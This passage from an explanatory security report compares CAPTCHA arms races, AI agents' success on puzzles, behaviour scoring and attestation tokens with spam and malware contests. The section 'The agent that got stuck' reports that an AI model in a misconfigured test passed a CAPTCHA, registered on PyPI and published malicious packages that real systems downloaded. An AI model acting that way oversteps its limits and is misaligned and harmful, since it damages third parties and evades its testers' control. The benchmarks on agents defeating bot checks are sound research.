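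All these rates are above 1%, the level at which researchers commonly consider a CAPTCHA broken. That standard makes sense if tries are almost free. But a bot with a 1% success rate fails 99 times for each success, so it would use up about 14 internet addresses if a website blocked each one after seven failures. Motoyama and colleagues calculated that a $10,000 solver with 1% accuracy would need two billion tries to break even. A CAPTCHA can therefore count as broken even when paying people to solve it is cheaper. Bursztein and colleagues said that reproducing their program would cost more than paying people to solve the puzzles.

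Between 2011 and 2013, reCAPTCHA strengthened its distortions, but the program's success rate hardly changed. Baidu switched to hollow letters, and the program's success rate on its puzzles rose from 38.68% to 55.22%. Websites could still change their puzzles quickly, but a change no longer guaranteed that existing methods would fail.

Websites also had little room to make the letters harder to separate. Bursztein and colleagues tested people and the program on 16,000 puzzles, moving the letters closer together one pixel at a time. Crowding the letters enough to bring the program's success rate close to zero would have left people solving fewer than 20% of the puzzles.

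### Google's house-number reader

Google already had a much more accurate text-reading system. *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues, 2013) describes a neural network built to read house numbers in street photographs. It takes in the whole picture and predicts how many characters there are and what each one is, so the characters don't have to be separated first. The team trained a similar network on the hardest category of reCAPTCHA puzzles, and it correctly read 99.8% of the words in a test of 100,000.

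An outside attacker would have found this hard to copy in 2013, because Google trained the network on millions of images from reCAPTCHA, which it owned. But the result showed that software could now read the distorted letters. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that distorted text alone had become a much weaker test.

Their work partly supports von Ahn and colleagues' argument. The program that broke the CAPTCHA could also do something useful, since Google had used its house-number reader to transcribe close to 100 million street numbers for its maps. But von Ahn and colleagues had also hoped that CAPTCHAs would push people to advance AI. Google mainly wanted better maps, and it broke the CAPTCHA to test how well the method worked on other text.

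### Learning from imitation puzzles

An attacker without Google's data could make their own. Ye, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Yet Another Text Captcha Solver*, collected only 500 real puzzles of each type and trained a program to produce imitations. A second program classified puzzles as real or imitation, and training continued until it caught fewer than 5% of the imitations. The researchers then generated 200,000 imitations with known answers, trained a solver on them, and refined it using the 500 real puzzles.

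The last adjustment raised the solver's success rate on Wikipedia's puzzles from 7%, after training only on imitations, to 78%. The table compares the final solvers with Bursztein and colleagues' program on the same types of puzzle.

| Puzzles | Bursztein and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA, 2011 | 22.67% | 87.4% |
| reCAPTCHA, 2013 | 22.34% | 90% |
| Baidu, 2011 | 38.68% | 83.1% |
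| Baidu, 2013 | 55.22% | 89% |
| eBay | 51.39% | 86.6% |
| Wikipedia | 28.29% | 78% |
| Yahoo | 5.33% | 75.1% |
| CNN | 51.09% | 51.6% |

The newer figures may be somewhat too favorable. The team tested puzzles from current websites only if three people had agreed on the answer, which would have removed some of the hardest. Many of the older puzzles were no longer in use, so the team took them from public collections or recreated them with similar software.

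The solver did much worse on Google's 2018 puzzles, solving only 3% of them. The letters were so distorted that the program could not imitate them well. However, the people labelling the test puzzles also struggled with many that the solver got wrong.

Ye and colleagues then asked 20 people to solve 100 artificial puzzles at six levels of difficulty. At five of the levels, the solver's success rate was within five percentage points of theirs, and at two of those five it was higher. The gap was so small that setting several puzzles in a row would not help tell people from the solver. At the hardest level, people solved 69% of the puzzles and the solver 40%, but the participants rated the usability of those puzzles at only 2.1 out of 5.

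The new method also lowers the break-even point. For each type of puzzle, collecting and labelling 500 examples took at most about four hours of work, and training took a few days of computing. If this costs $500 (an invented figure), an automated solver would need 1 million correct answers to pay for itself at the 2010 human wage of $0.50 per thousand, compared with 20 million before. That would take about 1.4 million tries at Ye and colleagues' 69.6% success rate on Microsoft's current puzzles, and 33 million at their 3% rate on Google's.

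Motoyama and colleagues' conclusion was reasonable in 2010, when a website could make an expensive solving program useless by changing its puzzles. It stopped being true because software could later be trained on a new type of puzzle with little effort, while websites could still use only puzzles that people could read. By 2018, software solved a larger share of puzzles than human solvers did on most text CAPTCHAs.

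How much attackers gained is less clear. Since 2010 they had been able to buy answers for a tenth of a cent each, so software could save them at most that much per puzzle. This may help explain why text CAPTCHAs remained common after researchers had broken them. In 2018, 32 of the 50 most popular websites still used the types that Ye and colleagues tested. If a website used the puzzle only to make attacks slightly more expensive, better software reduced that expense but left the website's other checks in place. Google's researchers wrote in 2013 that reCAPTCHA already used other evidence to decide whether a visitor was human, and that the distorted text increasingly served to get the visitor to interact with it.

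## Picture puzzles, behaviour scores and AI agents

As software got better at reading distorted text, Google began to rely more on other evidence about visitors. Its reCAPTCHA v2, released in 2014, starts with a box labelled "I'm not a robot". When a visitor clicks the box, Google's software uses evidence such as cookies from earlier browsing, the visitor's internet address and mouse movements to estimate how likely the visitor is to be a bot. Visitors who seem safe get a green tick, while the rest see a grid of photographs and have to select the squares that contain a given object, such as a bus.

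Some grids show nine separate photographs, while others cut one scene into 16 squares. Sometimes a new photograph replaces each one the visitor selects, and the visitor must continue until no buses are left. Google can give another grid to someone who answers correctly if the browsing evidence still looks suspicious.

reCAPTCHA v3, released in 2018, has no puzzle. It runs in the background and gives the website a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for visitors who seem human. The website decides what to do with the score. It might accept visitors who score above 0.7, ask those between 0.3 and 0.7 to confirm a text message, and refuse the rest.

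This makes v3 a detector with a threshold, like a spam filter, and its base rate is similar. In June 2026 the head of Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, put bots at around 56% of internet traffic, according to TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic*. Suppose a website gets that share of bots, and its detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of people. Of every 100 visits, it would correctly flag about 50 and wrongly flag about 2, so 96% of flagged visits would come from bots.

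But the website would still turn away one person in 20. With v2, someone who looks suspicious can get in by solving a grid, but a website that uses v3 has to offer them another way in.

### How software came to pass the picture grids

*CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) reviews a decade of attacks on reCAPTCHA v2. In 2016 Suphannee Sivakorn and colleagues solved about 71% of its image puzzles with software that labelled photographs. In 2020 Hossen and colleagues solved 83%, taking about 20 seconds per puzzle. In 2024 Andreas Plesner and colleagues reported that their bot passed in every session.

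The 100% can't be compared directly with the earlier figures, because a session counted as passed however many puzzles it took. A solver that gets 70% of puzzles right would pass within four tries 99% of the time (1 − 0.3⁴ = 0.992), if Google kept offering new puzzles. Plesner's classifier identified only about 82% of individual pictures correctly.

Plesner and colleagues also found no significant difference between the number of puzzles their bot had to solve and the number people had to solve, so by then the pictures were little help in telling bots from people.

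The browsing evidence seemed to matter more. When the bot had a real user's cookies and history and imitated mouse movements, it had to solve a median of 2 puzzles. The median rose to 5 without the cookies and history, and to 13 without the mouse movements. When the bot stopped varying its internet address, Google blocked it after 20 runs. Attackers can fake this evidence, but to do so on a large scale they need many addresses and plausible browsing records, which are probably harder to obtain than a picture classifier that anyone can download.

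### General models and unfamiliar puzzles

Plesner's bot could recognise only the 13 kinds of picture it was trained on, so it skipped puzzles about boats, taxis, tractors and stairs. A website could have stopped it by asking about boats more often. Vision-language models, which take pictures and written instructions and reply in text, do not have this weakness because they can attempt unfamiliar puzzles.

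Halligan, a solver that Xiwen Teoh and colleagues described in 2025, used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Halligan solved 60.7% of puzzles across 26 types and 68% of those from reCAPTCHA v2. When the researchers added visual noise or advertising banners, its success rate fell by 15 to 50 percentage points. Each solution took a median of 22 seconds and cost 2.4 cents. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that paid human solvers charge roughly 0.5 to 2 cents, so an attacker would not have saved money by switching from them to Halligan.

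Wang and colleagues tested seven set-ups of 2025 models on 378 puzzles of 18 types to see which puzzles general models still fail. The set-ups were GPT-5 (August), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL (September), GPT-5.1 with and without extended reasoning (November), and two versions of Gemini 2.5 from earlier in the year. With instructions tailored to each puzzle type, the models solved an average of 43% at the first attempt. GPT-5 did best, with 61%.

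On 11 of the 18 types, including selecting animals and recognising objects, the average was above 40%. This is enough for an attacker who can retry. With three tries, a 40% chance of solving each puzzle becomes a 78% chance of solving at least one, and a 60% chance becomes 94%.

The average stayed below 20% on six types, including adding up dice, clicking icons in a given order and finding the largest of several areas. The models often interpreted the task correctly but misread the image or clicked in the wrong place. GPT-5 gave the total of one set of dice as 92 when it was 69. In another puzzle, it described a correct way to trace a path and then clicked more than 700 pixels from the path's end.

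Wang and colleagues used these weaknesses to make an easy puzzle harder. The solver had to click within 15 pixels of each of an animal's visible eyes, instead of selecting the squares that contained the animal. The success rates of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 fell from over 95% to zero, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from over 90% to zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 23% and Qwen3-VL 20%. The researchers expected people to find the new puzzle natural, but a website would need to check this, especially with people who use small screens or have unsteady hands.

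Some of the hard puzzle types may soon get easier for models. Showing GPT-5 two solved examples first raised its success rate at matching rotated objects from zero to 50%. Giving it a memory of its earlier attempts helped much less. In a test of nine difficult types, with only five sessions for each, its average chance of success within three tries was 24%, compared with an estimated 21% without memory.

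### Why the 2026 results look so different

In 2026 researchers reported success rates on CAPTCHAs ranging from about 6% to 90% for AI agents, here meaning models that can operate a web browser. An agent has to work out the answer and then enter it with clicks and drags. The rates differ mainly because the researchers chose different puzzles and rules.

The low figure comes from Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*. They first showed that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, both from late 2025, solved every animal-selection puzzle in their test and 80% to 90% of Bingo puzzles, which require swapping two pictures to complete a row. They then designed 27 new types of puzzle, such as following an object that disappears and returns, or assembling a jigsaw from moving pieces. People solved 98.8% of the new puzzles, in an average of 31 seconds. GPT-5.2, the best of the six models tested,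 solved 5.9%.

Running GPT-5.2 on the new puzzles cost $3,122. Its scores on individual types are all multiples of 20%, which suggests that it attempted five puzzles of each type. If so, it solved 8 of 135, at about $390 per solution.

These results show that websites can still find tasks that are easy for people and very hard for current agents. The results don't measure how agents do on ordinary CAPTCHAs, because Liu and colleagues kept a puzzle type only if Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30% of a trial set and people solved more than 90%. The team also ran most agents through one program, Browser-Use, which may have lowered their scores. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, solved 1.5% of a smaller set with Browser-Use and 4.4% with Anthropic's Cowork, a difference of only four puzzles.

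The 90% comes from *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight agents on ten better-known types of CAPTCHA. The table shows the success rates of the three leading agents, all based on models from early 2026. Five of the ten types have harder versions, and eight have checks on actions.

| Agent | Ordinary puzzles | Cluttered page | Harder versions | Actions also checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
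| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 79% | 62% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 66% | 24% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 70% | 37% | 26% |

In the last column, an agent had to give the right answer and reach it in a plausible way, for example by dragging a piece into place with a continuous movement. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 88% of the same eight types when only the answer counted. Checking how visitors solve a puzzle can therefore catch agents that the puzzle no longer stops. But Song and colleagues wrote the rules for their own test and did not try to reproduce a real website's defences. A rule that rejects an agent for a clumsy drag could also reject some people.

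Training on similar puzzles can make a small model as good as much larger ones. *CAPTCHAARENA* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested people and AI models on 4,000 puzzles of 20 types. Two people solved 94.1% of them, while GPT-5.4 (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026) and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) scored between 49% and 69%. A small model trained for the task solved 71.7%. Before training it solved only 11.4%, largely because it seldom pressed the submit button, so some of its failures had little to do with how well it could see the puzzles.

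Four of the 20 types accounted for three-fifths of the remaining gap between the trained model and people. On the other 16, the model was only about 12 percentage points behind on average.

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *MirrorCAPTCHA*, where they weighted puzzles by how often someone browsing the web would meet each type. They estimated this by identifying the CAPTCHAs on 2,095 websites and simulating visits that followed links between the sites. Their small trained model had a weighted pass rate 9.4% higher than that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the next best. Attackers have a reason to train a model for a puzzle used on a popular website, so a puzzle that defeats today's general models may not protect such a site for long.

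### The agent that got stuck

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a report on security tests in which a configuration error had connected its models to the open internet, although the testers had told them they were in a simulation. During one test, Claude Mythos 5, one of the most capable AI models, tried to register with PyPI, a public index of Python software. It had to pass a CAPTCHA, which appeared to have stopped it. Anthropic dated the earliest of these incidents to April 2026 and stopped all such tests on 23 July.

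Dellinger (2026), in *AI Models Can Crack Everything But CAPTCHAs*, described how the model repeatedly checked the same pictures for the shape that did not match the others. The challenge expired before the model chose one. Its record of the test ran to 1,022 pages, according to Capelouto (2026) in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*.

The headlines left out that the CAPTCHA delayed the agent but did not stop it. According to InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian news report that cites Anthropic, the model read a distorted-text CAPTCHA easily but struggled with near-identical pictures of crocodiles and frogs. It learned to choose correctly, but at first its reasoning took more than two minutes, so its answers arrived too late. Once it worked faster, it passed the test, opened an account and published three versions of a malicious package, which 15 real systems downloaded.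 The AI Incident Database's *Claude Mythos 5* page also lists the package as reportedly published.

*Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) contrasted this episode with unofficial reports that OpenAI's 2026 model GPT-6 Astra had completed all 48 levels of the game "I'm Not a Robot". Schneier concluded, "It's hard to know what to believe right now." Even if the reports are true, completing a game does not show that a model can pass a working website's checks.

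Recent models recognise most ordinary pictures but are less reliable at noticing small differences, clicking on exact positions and carrying out several steps in order. Claude Opus 4.6 solved at least 96% of the puzzles in eight of the ten types that Song and colleagues tested, but only about 56% of those that required clicking icons in a given order. Extra reasoning helps little. When Liu and colleagues let Gemini 3 Flash reason for longer, its success rate on their new puzzles rose only from 0.6% to 3.2%.

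A time limit is also a useful defence against agents that reason for a long time. Some agents in Liu and colleagues' test spent between 16 and 77 minutes on a single difficult puzzle. A two-minute limit would have stopped them while leaving most people plenty of time. But the Mythos 5 episode suggests that an agent can learn to answer faster. None of these benchmarks included GPT-6 Astra, so their scores may already be out of date.

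### Altering the pictures to fool the solver

A website can also use evasion against the attacker, by making changes to a photograph that are too small to bother a person but can make an image classifier misidentify it. Salman and Bicakci tested whether such changes would stop a solver that learns from its own answers.

Their solver combines a fast classifier, which Plesner and colleagues had published, with a slower vision-language model that takes over when the classifier's confidence is low. The researchers acted as a website operator who knew about the classifier but not the slower model. They altered each picture to fool the classifier, and its accuracy fell from 83% to 0%. The slower model's accuracy fell only from 79% to 75%, because it processes pictures differently.

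The solver then retrained its classifier on the altered pictures, using the slower model's answers as labels. The classifier's accuracy on these pictures recovered to 65%, or 71% when the researchers supplied correct labels instead. However, its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 83% to 73%.

Salman and Bicakci simulated a year in which the website made new alterations to its pictures every month, to see whether repeating the attack would defeat the solver. In some months the solver's accuracy fell almost to zero, but it always recovered after retraining, to between 60% and 64% on average.

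The slower model mislabelled about 30% of the altered training pictures, but these errors helped the solver. The website designed each attack by training its own copy of the classifier. When the website could copy the training exactly, the solver averaged only 28% on newly altered pictures. The solver averaged 58% when it learned from the imperfect labels, because the website could not reproduce them and its copy was too different for the attack to carry over fully.

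A simulation like this can show whether a particular defence would work if both sides behaved as assumed. It gives good reason to doubt that altering pictures against a known classifier will keep a solver out for long. But the simulated website had only one response, so the results can't show how a real contest between Google and attackers would go. A real website could also attack the slower model, introduce new kinds of puzzle or block the solver's internet address. Blocking would cut off the steady supply of altered pictures that the solver learned from in the simulation.

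The researchers also tried the solver on Google's public demonstration page for v2. It passed in all 100 sessions and solved 88% of the 206 puzzles at the first attempt. The median session took 35 seconds. Unlike Plesner's bot, it did not need to borrow cookies or imitate human mouse movements. Salman and Bicakci attribute this to its use of an ordinary browser without automation software, which leaves traces that websites can detect. However, a demonstration page protects nothing valuable, so Google may be more lenient there than on a busy sign-up page, and 100 sessions would hardly look like a large attack.

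### Asking who vouches for the visitor

If software can do whatever a website asks of people, the website needs evidence other than ability, and the visitor's device can provide some. In device attestation, a phone or computer uses a secret key stored in its hardware to sign a statement that it is genuine and running approved software. The website then checks the signature. A bot on a rented server can't produce a valid signature, however good it is at puzzles, and the visitor doesn't have to do anything.

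A key that identified the same device to every website would let those websites track the device's owner. In June 2026 Cloudflare announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), a system intended to prevent such tracking, which it is developing with Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Shopify. A website with strong evidence that a visitor is a person would give the visitor's browser anonymous tokens. The browser could later present one to a second website to show that a person, or an agent acting for a person, was behind the visit. The second website would not learn who the visitor was, which sites they had visited or who had vouched for them.

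Blind signatures are an established way to make tokens anonymous. The browser picks a random number, disguises it mathematically and sends the disguised number to the issuer. The issuer signs it, and the browser removes the disguise, leaving a valid signature on the original number, which the issuer has never seen. When the browser later uses the token, even the issuer can't match it to the person who received it.

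A visitor with a token can still be dishonest, just as a message that passes DMARC can still be a fraud. Criminals could use the tokens on infected computers. Suppose, for illustration, that each computer gets ten tokens a day. The 40,864 computers that Kanich and colleagues saw reporting to the Storm botnet could then have opened about 400,000 accounts a day. At the $3 a month that one botnet operator charged per computer, each token would cost about one cent, ten times the price of a CAPTCHA answer at $1 per thousand. Tokens would make abuse more expensive, mainly because each computer gets a limited number.

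Websites also need a way to admit some agents. A shop may welcome a bot that compares prices for its user, because the visit could lead to a sale. Such an agent could identify itself by signing its requests, much as a mail server signs messages under DKIM, and the shop could check the signature against a key published by the agent's maker. The shop could then judge the maker by its past behaviour and limit what its agents may do. A malicious agent would not identify itself, so the shop would still need a detector for unsigned requests. PACT is also meant to help, since a browser could present a token for an agent that its user is supervising.

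These systems replace a test that anyone can try with a decision about whom to trust. TechSpot points out that nobody has explained what "strong knowledge of personhood" would require. Under the PACT proposal, the system should not exclude particular devices or browsers, but the criteria could still make some less likely to receive tokens. Someone with an old phone, a shared library computer or a browser that deletes its history might have trouble proving they are a person. An issuer may also need to know a lot about people to vouch for them, even if the token reveals nothing.

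Puzzles also exclude some people. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs can be especially hard for people with disabilities, and puzzles that depend on motion, depth or precise dragging could make this worse. Those who could get a token would not have to solve the puzzle.

### Who is ahead

Attackers are ahead on picture grids, judging by the share of puzzles they solve. Software has passed reCAPTCHA v2 in every session of two studies, and retries make up for most of its mistakes. Defenders can still design puzzles that stop nearly all general agents, but those puzzles have mostly been tested on models that had not trained on them. The history of text CAPTCHAs suggests this would change if the puzzles were widely used.

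As with text CAPTCHAs, automated solving saves attackers relatively little money, because they could already buy answers cheaply from people. It makes a bigger difference to AI agents that encounter a CAPTCHA during another task, because they can now often continue without hiring anyone to solve it.

It is harder to say who is ahead on behaviour scores. Google can compare visits across many websites, while outsiders can only send a bot and see whether it gets in. Salman and Bicakci's 100 sessions show that a small number of automated visits can pass. A concert ticket seller is more worried about 100,000 visits in an hour. Attempts on that scale need many internet addresses and devices, and Google blocked Plesner's bot after 20 runs from one address.

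## What decided the contests

The seven contests differ in who produces the inputs, who can test them and the consequences of a mistake. The first table lists prices as researchers measured them at the time, so they are only a rough guide to today's prices.

| Contest | Who generates | Who recognises | Who gets feedback | Cost of a false positive | Cost of one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words added to spam | Spammer | Spam filter | Spammer with a test account | Lost mail | About 0.008 cents a message |
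| Poisoned training mail | Spammer | Spam filter, after retraining | Spammer, but only after retraining | Lost mail | 101 very long messages in one experiment |
| Bulk spam | Spammer | Filters, blocklists and reputation systems | Spammer from test accounts, provider from user reports | Lost mail | About 0.008 cents a message |
| Polymorphic viruses | Virus | Antivirus scanner | Virus writer with a copy of the scanner | Blocked program | Almost nothing per copy, but weeks or months for a new engine |
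| Learned malware classifiers | Malware author | Classifier | Author with a copy of the classifier | Blocked program | A little computing time |
| Text CAPTCHAs | Website | Solving program or paid worker | Solver, at once | Person turned away | 0.1 cents for a human answer |
| Picture puzzles and behaviour scores | Website makes the puzzles, visitor produces the behaviour | Solver reads the puzzles, website judges the behaviour | Visitor, who finds out whether they got in | Person turned away | 0.5 to 2.4 cents a puzzle |

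The second table shows who is ahead on each of the three measures.

| Contest | Share caught | Attackers' costs and earnings | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words added to spam | Defender, if the filter retrains | Defender for personal filters, attacker for large shared ones | Defender |
| Poisoned training mail | Attacker in experiments, probably defender in practice | Defender | Defender |
| Bulk spam | Defender | Defender, except against spammers with their own botnet | Defender |
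| Polymorphic viruses | Defender, once scanners used emulation | Defender | Defender |
| Learned malware classifiers | Attacker against a lone classifier, defender with a full product | Unclear | Defender |
| Text CAPTCHAs | Attacker | Attacker, except on low-value sites | Attacker |
| Picture puzzles and behaviour scores | Attacker on puzzles, unclear on behaviour | Unclear for large attacks | Mixed |

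### Generating and recognising

In 2010 Motoyama and colleagues wrote that arms races in computer security usually favour the attacker, because the attacker produces new examples and the defender has to recognise them, which is almost always much harder. CAPTCHAs reverse these roles, so by this reasoning they should favour the defender.

The side that produced the material mostly lost. Defenders contained the bulk spam and polymorphic viruses that attackers produced, and attackers' software learned to solve the CAPTCHAs that websites produced. Malware classifiers that work alone are an exception, since attackers can use automatic tools to get most altered files past them.

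Part of the mismatch depends on what counts as success. Motoyama and colleagues judged CAPTCHAs on three jobs. They thought CAPTCHAs had succeeded in telling people and computers apart, because no general solving program existed, but had failed to prevent automated access, because attackers could buy answers. They also thought CAPTCHAs still kept out attackers who earned too little to pay for answers. Only the first of these judgements has clearly been overturned. These distinctions don't explain why defenders did so well against spam.

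The rule needs to allow for limits on what the generator can change. A spammer can reword a message endlessly but still needs a computer to send it from. A polymorphic virus can have billions of decryptors, but they all have to restore the same body. A website can distort the letters in a CAPTCHA only as far as people can still read them. Generating is therefore an advantage only if the generator can easily change everything the recogniser might use without stopping the input from doing its job.

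Recognition can also become easier, as it did for text CAPTCHAs once attackers no longer had to design a new method by hand for each kind of puzzle.

The revised rule fits most of the contests, but this is weak support because the outcomes were already known. Predicting the outcome of a new contest would require measuring in advance how much the generator can change. Bursztein and colleagues came close to doing this in 2014, when their test of crowded letters showed that websites were running out of ways to change their CAPTCHAs. Four years later, Ye and colleagues' solver did nearly as well as people.

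### Better learning and faster responses

A simpler explanation is that the side with the better learning software wins. Text CAPTCHAs fit this explanation well, because solvers learned to read new distortions faster than websites could find ones that only people could read.

Better learning explains the spam contest less well. Lowd and Meek's maximum-entropy filter caught more ordinary spam than naive Bayes, but it was easier to fool for an attacker who could test messages against it. Better learning also can't explain why most of the Storm botnet's undelivered messages failed, since more than three-quarters of all its messages failed before a content filter could examine them.

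Moving last helps a side only if its change affects something the opponent relies on. In Lowd and Meek's experiment, retraining restored almost all of the spam filters' performance, and the spammer had no chance to respond. But when reCAPTCHA strengthened its distortions, Bursztein and colleagues' program did about as well as before.

In a real contest, the other side soon replies, so it also matters how long each move works. Stein, Chen and Mangla (2011), in *Facebook Immune System*, divide an attack on the social network into four phases:

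1. The attack runs unnoticed.
2. Facebook notices it and prepares a response.
3. The response works, but the attacker has not realised.
4. The attacker realises and prepares a new version.

Attackers benefit during the first two phases, so Facebook tried to shorten those and lengthen the others. For example, it could hide a suspected phisher's messages from everyone except the phisher, who would take longer to discover that the attack had stopped working.

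AI Village's *AI Cyber League*, a guide to a competition in attacking and defending AI systems, recommends tracking how long attackers need to find a reliable way past a detector and how long the defender takes to respond. If these times are *B* and *R*, and the attackers start again after each response, then

share of the time that attacks work = *R* / (*B* + *R*)

Suppose attackers need nine days to find a way past the detector and the defender needs one day to block it. Attacks then work 10% of the time. If the defender responds within an hour instead, they work only about 0.5% of the time, even though the detector is no harder to beat.

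A quick response may therefore be better than a more accurate but slower one. Stein and colleagues would rather respond today with a false positive rate of 2%, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than respond a day later with a rate of 1%, when it affects 100,000.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, a related theoretical study from 2026, compared spending on preventing break-ins with spending on ending them quickly. In its model, all extra money was best spent on ending break-ins quickly when attacks were cheapest, but some was worth spending on prevention when attacks cost twice as much. The result depends on the costs assumed in the model, but it suggests why a defender who faces constant cheap attacks might concentrate on responding.

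### What an attempt costs and what a success earns

The cost of each attempt does not seem to decide the contest on its own. Sending a spam message costs less than a tenth as much as buying a CAPTCHA answer, yet defenders have done much better against spam than with CAPTCHAs. Cost may still matter on an obscure blog, where a spam comment may earn less than the tenth of a cent needed to buy a CAPTCHA answer.

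The cost of each success is a better guide. Storm sent 12 million messages per sale. At the going rate of $80 per million, those messages would have cost about $990, while the sale was worth about $98. A CAPTCHA-solving service got most of its answers right, so a correct answer cost little more than a tenth of a cent. Targeted fraud survives good filtering because one diverted salary can pay for a very large number of failed attempts.

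This comparison can show whether an attack is worthwhile, but to explain why so few of Storm's messages led to sales, we have to look at what stopped them.

Motoyama and colleagues argued that a website should rely on CAPTCHAs until an attacker is about to break even, and then switch to something more expensive, such as confirmation by text message. Most visitors would never reach that point. The owner of one CAPTCHA-solving service told them that 5 to 10 of its thousands of customers produced 75% of its traffic. That is consistent with their view that the attackers who remain despite CAPTCHAs are mainly those who can profit most from each answer.

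### Signals that are expensive to fake

Bulk spam best fits the idea that a side wins when it has signals its opponent can't easily fake. Stein and colleagues describe a similar contest on Facebook. Phishers sent messages with predictable subject lines, and when Facebook filtered them, the phishers disguised the text with punctuation and images. Facebook then began to use user reports and the senders' IP addresses. The phishers now needed botnets and proxies around the world, and this attack ended. The researchers recommend choosing signals partly by how hard they are for an attacker to change, even if other signals would make the detector more accurate at first.

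This is close to the revised rule about generating, but stated for the recogniser. It also helps explain why text CAPTCHAs stopped working. Reading distorted letters was hard for software in 2003 but easy by 2018, so solving a CAPTCHA became much weaker evidence that a user was human.

Attackers can also steal a signal they can't fake. A hijacked Facebook account comes with friends who trust its owner, and attackers used such accounts more carefully than fake ones. Malware on a victim's computer uses the victim's normal internet address. One malware family, Koobface, got victims to solve Facebook's CAPTCHAs by warning them that their computers would otherwise shut down. Stein and colleagues found that the most effective response to malware was to use reports from people who received its messages.

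Poisoning fits this explanation worst. Spammers could easily send misleading training mail, but few seem to have tried to ruin a filter, because they had little to gain. The difficulty of faking a signal and the gain from success together explain more of the outcomes than either does alone. Speed affects how long an advantage lasts.

### Attackers who mostly guess

Many researchers study attacks that use gradients, which measure how each small change to an input would affect a model's score. An attacker can use gradients to find the most effective changes, but normally needs access to the model's internals to calculate them.

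Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence that criminals compute gradients to evade detectors. They found none in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. A security company then gave them about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that its detector had been uncertain about. Most were unlike the pages in the training data. The researchers examined a few of the others and found tricks known for decades.

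*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) says that the phishing pages evaded the detector. In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues claim only that the detector was unsure and human experts had to check the pages.

They also examined a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few tests as possible. The winning team needed 320 tests but was the last of the leading teams to submit. The third-placed team used 608 tests and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Counting only the tests therefore leaves out the time people spent. The researchers also reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning and found that only three gave any cost in money, and none included people's time.

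A real detector is also usually part of a larger system. Facebook's spam detector had four layers, and the first ones were meant to stop large-scale attacks, including repeated testing. Spammers did not get an immediate verdict, so they could not easily tell what had caught them. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks that relied on repeated testing worked less well on live cloud services than earlier research had claimed.

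*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) describes an attack on a spam filter sold by Proofpoint. Researchers used information that the product left in emails to copy one of its models, and learned how to get past the original. Other parts of the filtering system still worked.

They also calculated when a company should accept lower accuracy in return for a classifier that resists attacks. Let *A* be the ordinary classifier's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks and *z* the accuracy lost by switching. If every attack fools the ordinary classifier, the more resistant one treats attacks like any other input, and all errors cost the same, switching is worthwhile when

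*z* < *A* × *p*

If accuracy is 95% and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the company should give up no more than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the limit rises to about 9 points. The calculation leaves out the extra cost of training, and the answer depends heavily on the share of attacks, *p*, which a company may not know.

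Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that no real attackers use gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also says there is no concrete evidence of gradient-based attacks on intrusion detectors, but it cites their 2023 work, so it isn't independent confirmation. Attackers may not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could instead try random changes and keep whichever work best. TheMailer, the kit that rewrites blocked scam emails until they get through, already automates a similar search. Attackers may therefore rely less on simple tricks as such tools spread.

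### When both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both put more into a contest. One of their models concerns security flaws in software. Suppose a program has *N* unknown flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, and the defender independently finds and fixes *D*. On average,

flaws the attacker can use = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

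If a system has ten flaws and each side finds one, the attacker can use 0.9 flaws on average. If each side finds five, the average rises to 2.5. It falls back to 0.9 when each finds nine, and to zero when each finds all ten. More investment by both sides helps the attacker at first, because the two sides tend to find different flaws, but later it helps the defender, who has by then fixed almost everything the attacker could find.

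Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this pattern if four conditions hold:

- A defender who fully covers a point can stop attacks there.
- The defender can eventually cover every point.
- Before then, the attacker can find gaps.
- The attack as a whole succeeds if it gets through somewhere and fails if it is stopped everywhere.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition, because defensive missiles sometimes miss and a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of them. In the researchers' model, doubling the missiles on both sides doubles the number of hits.

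They did not model detectors and left phishing for future work, so applying their ideas to these contests is speculative. It may be most useful to ask whether a defender can cover every point. No filter can cover every possible wording of a spam message, and a filter that misses 1% of spam misses twice as many messages when the volume doubles, much as in the missile model. But spammers also depended on banks, which were far fewer than the possible wordings, so defenders had a better chance of covering them.

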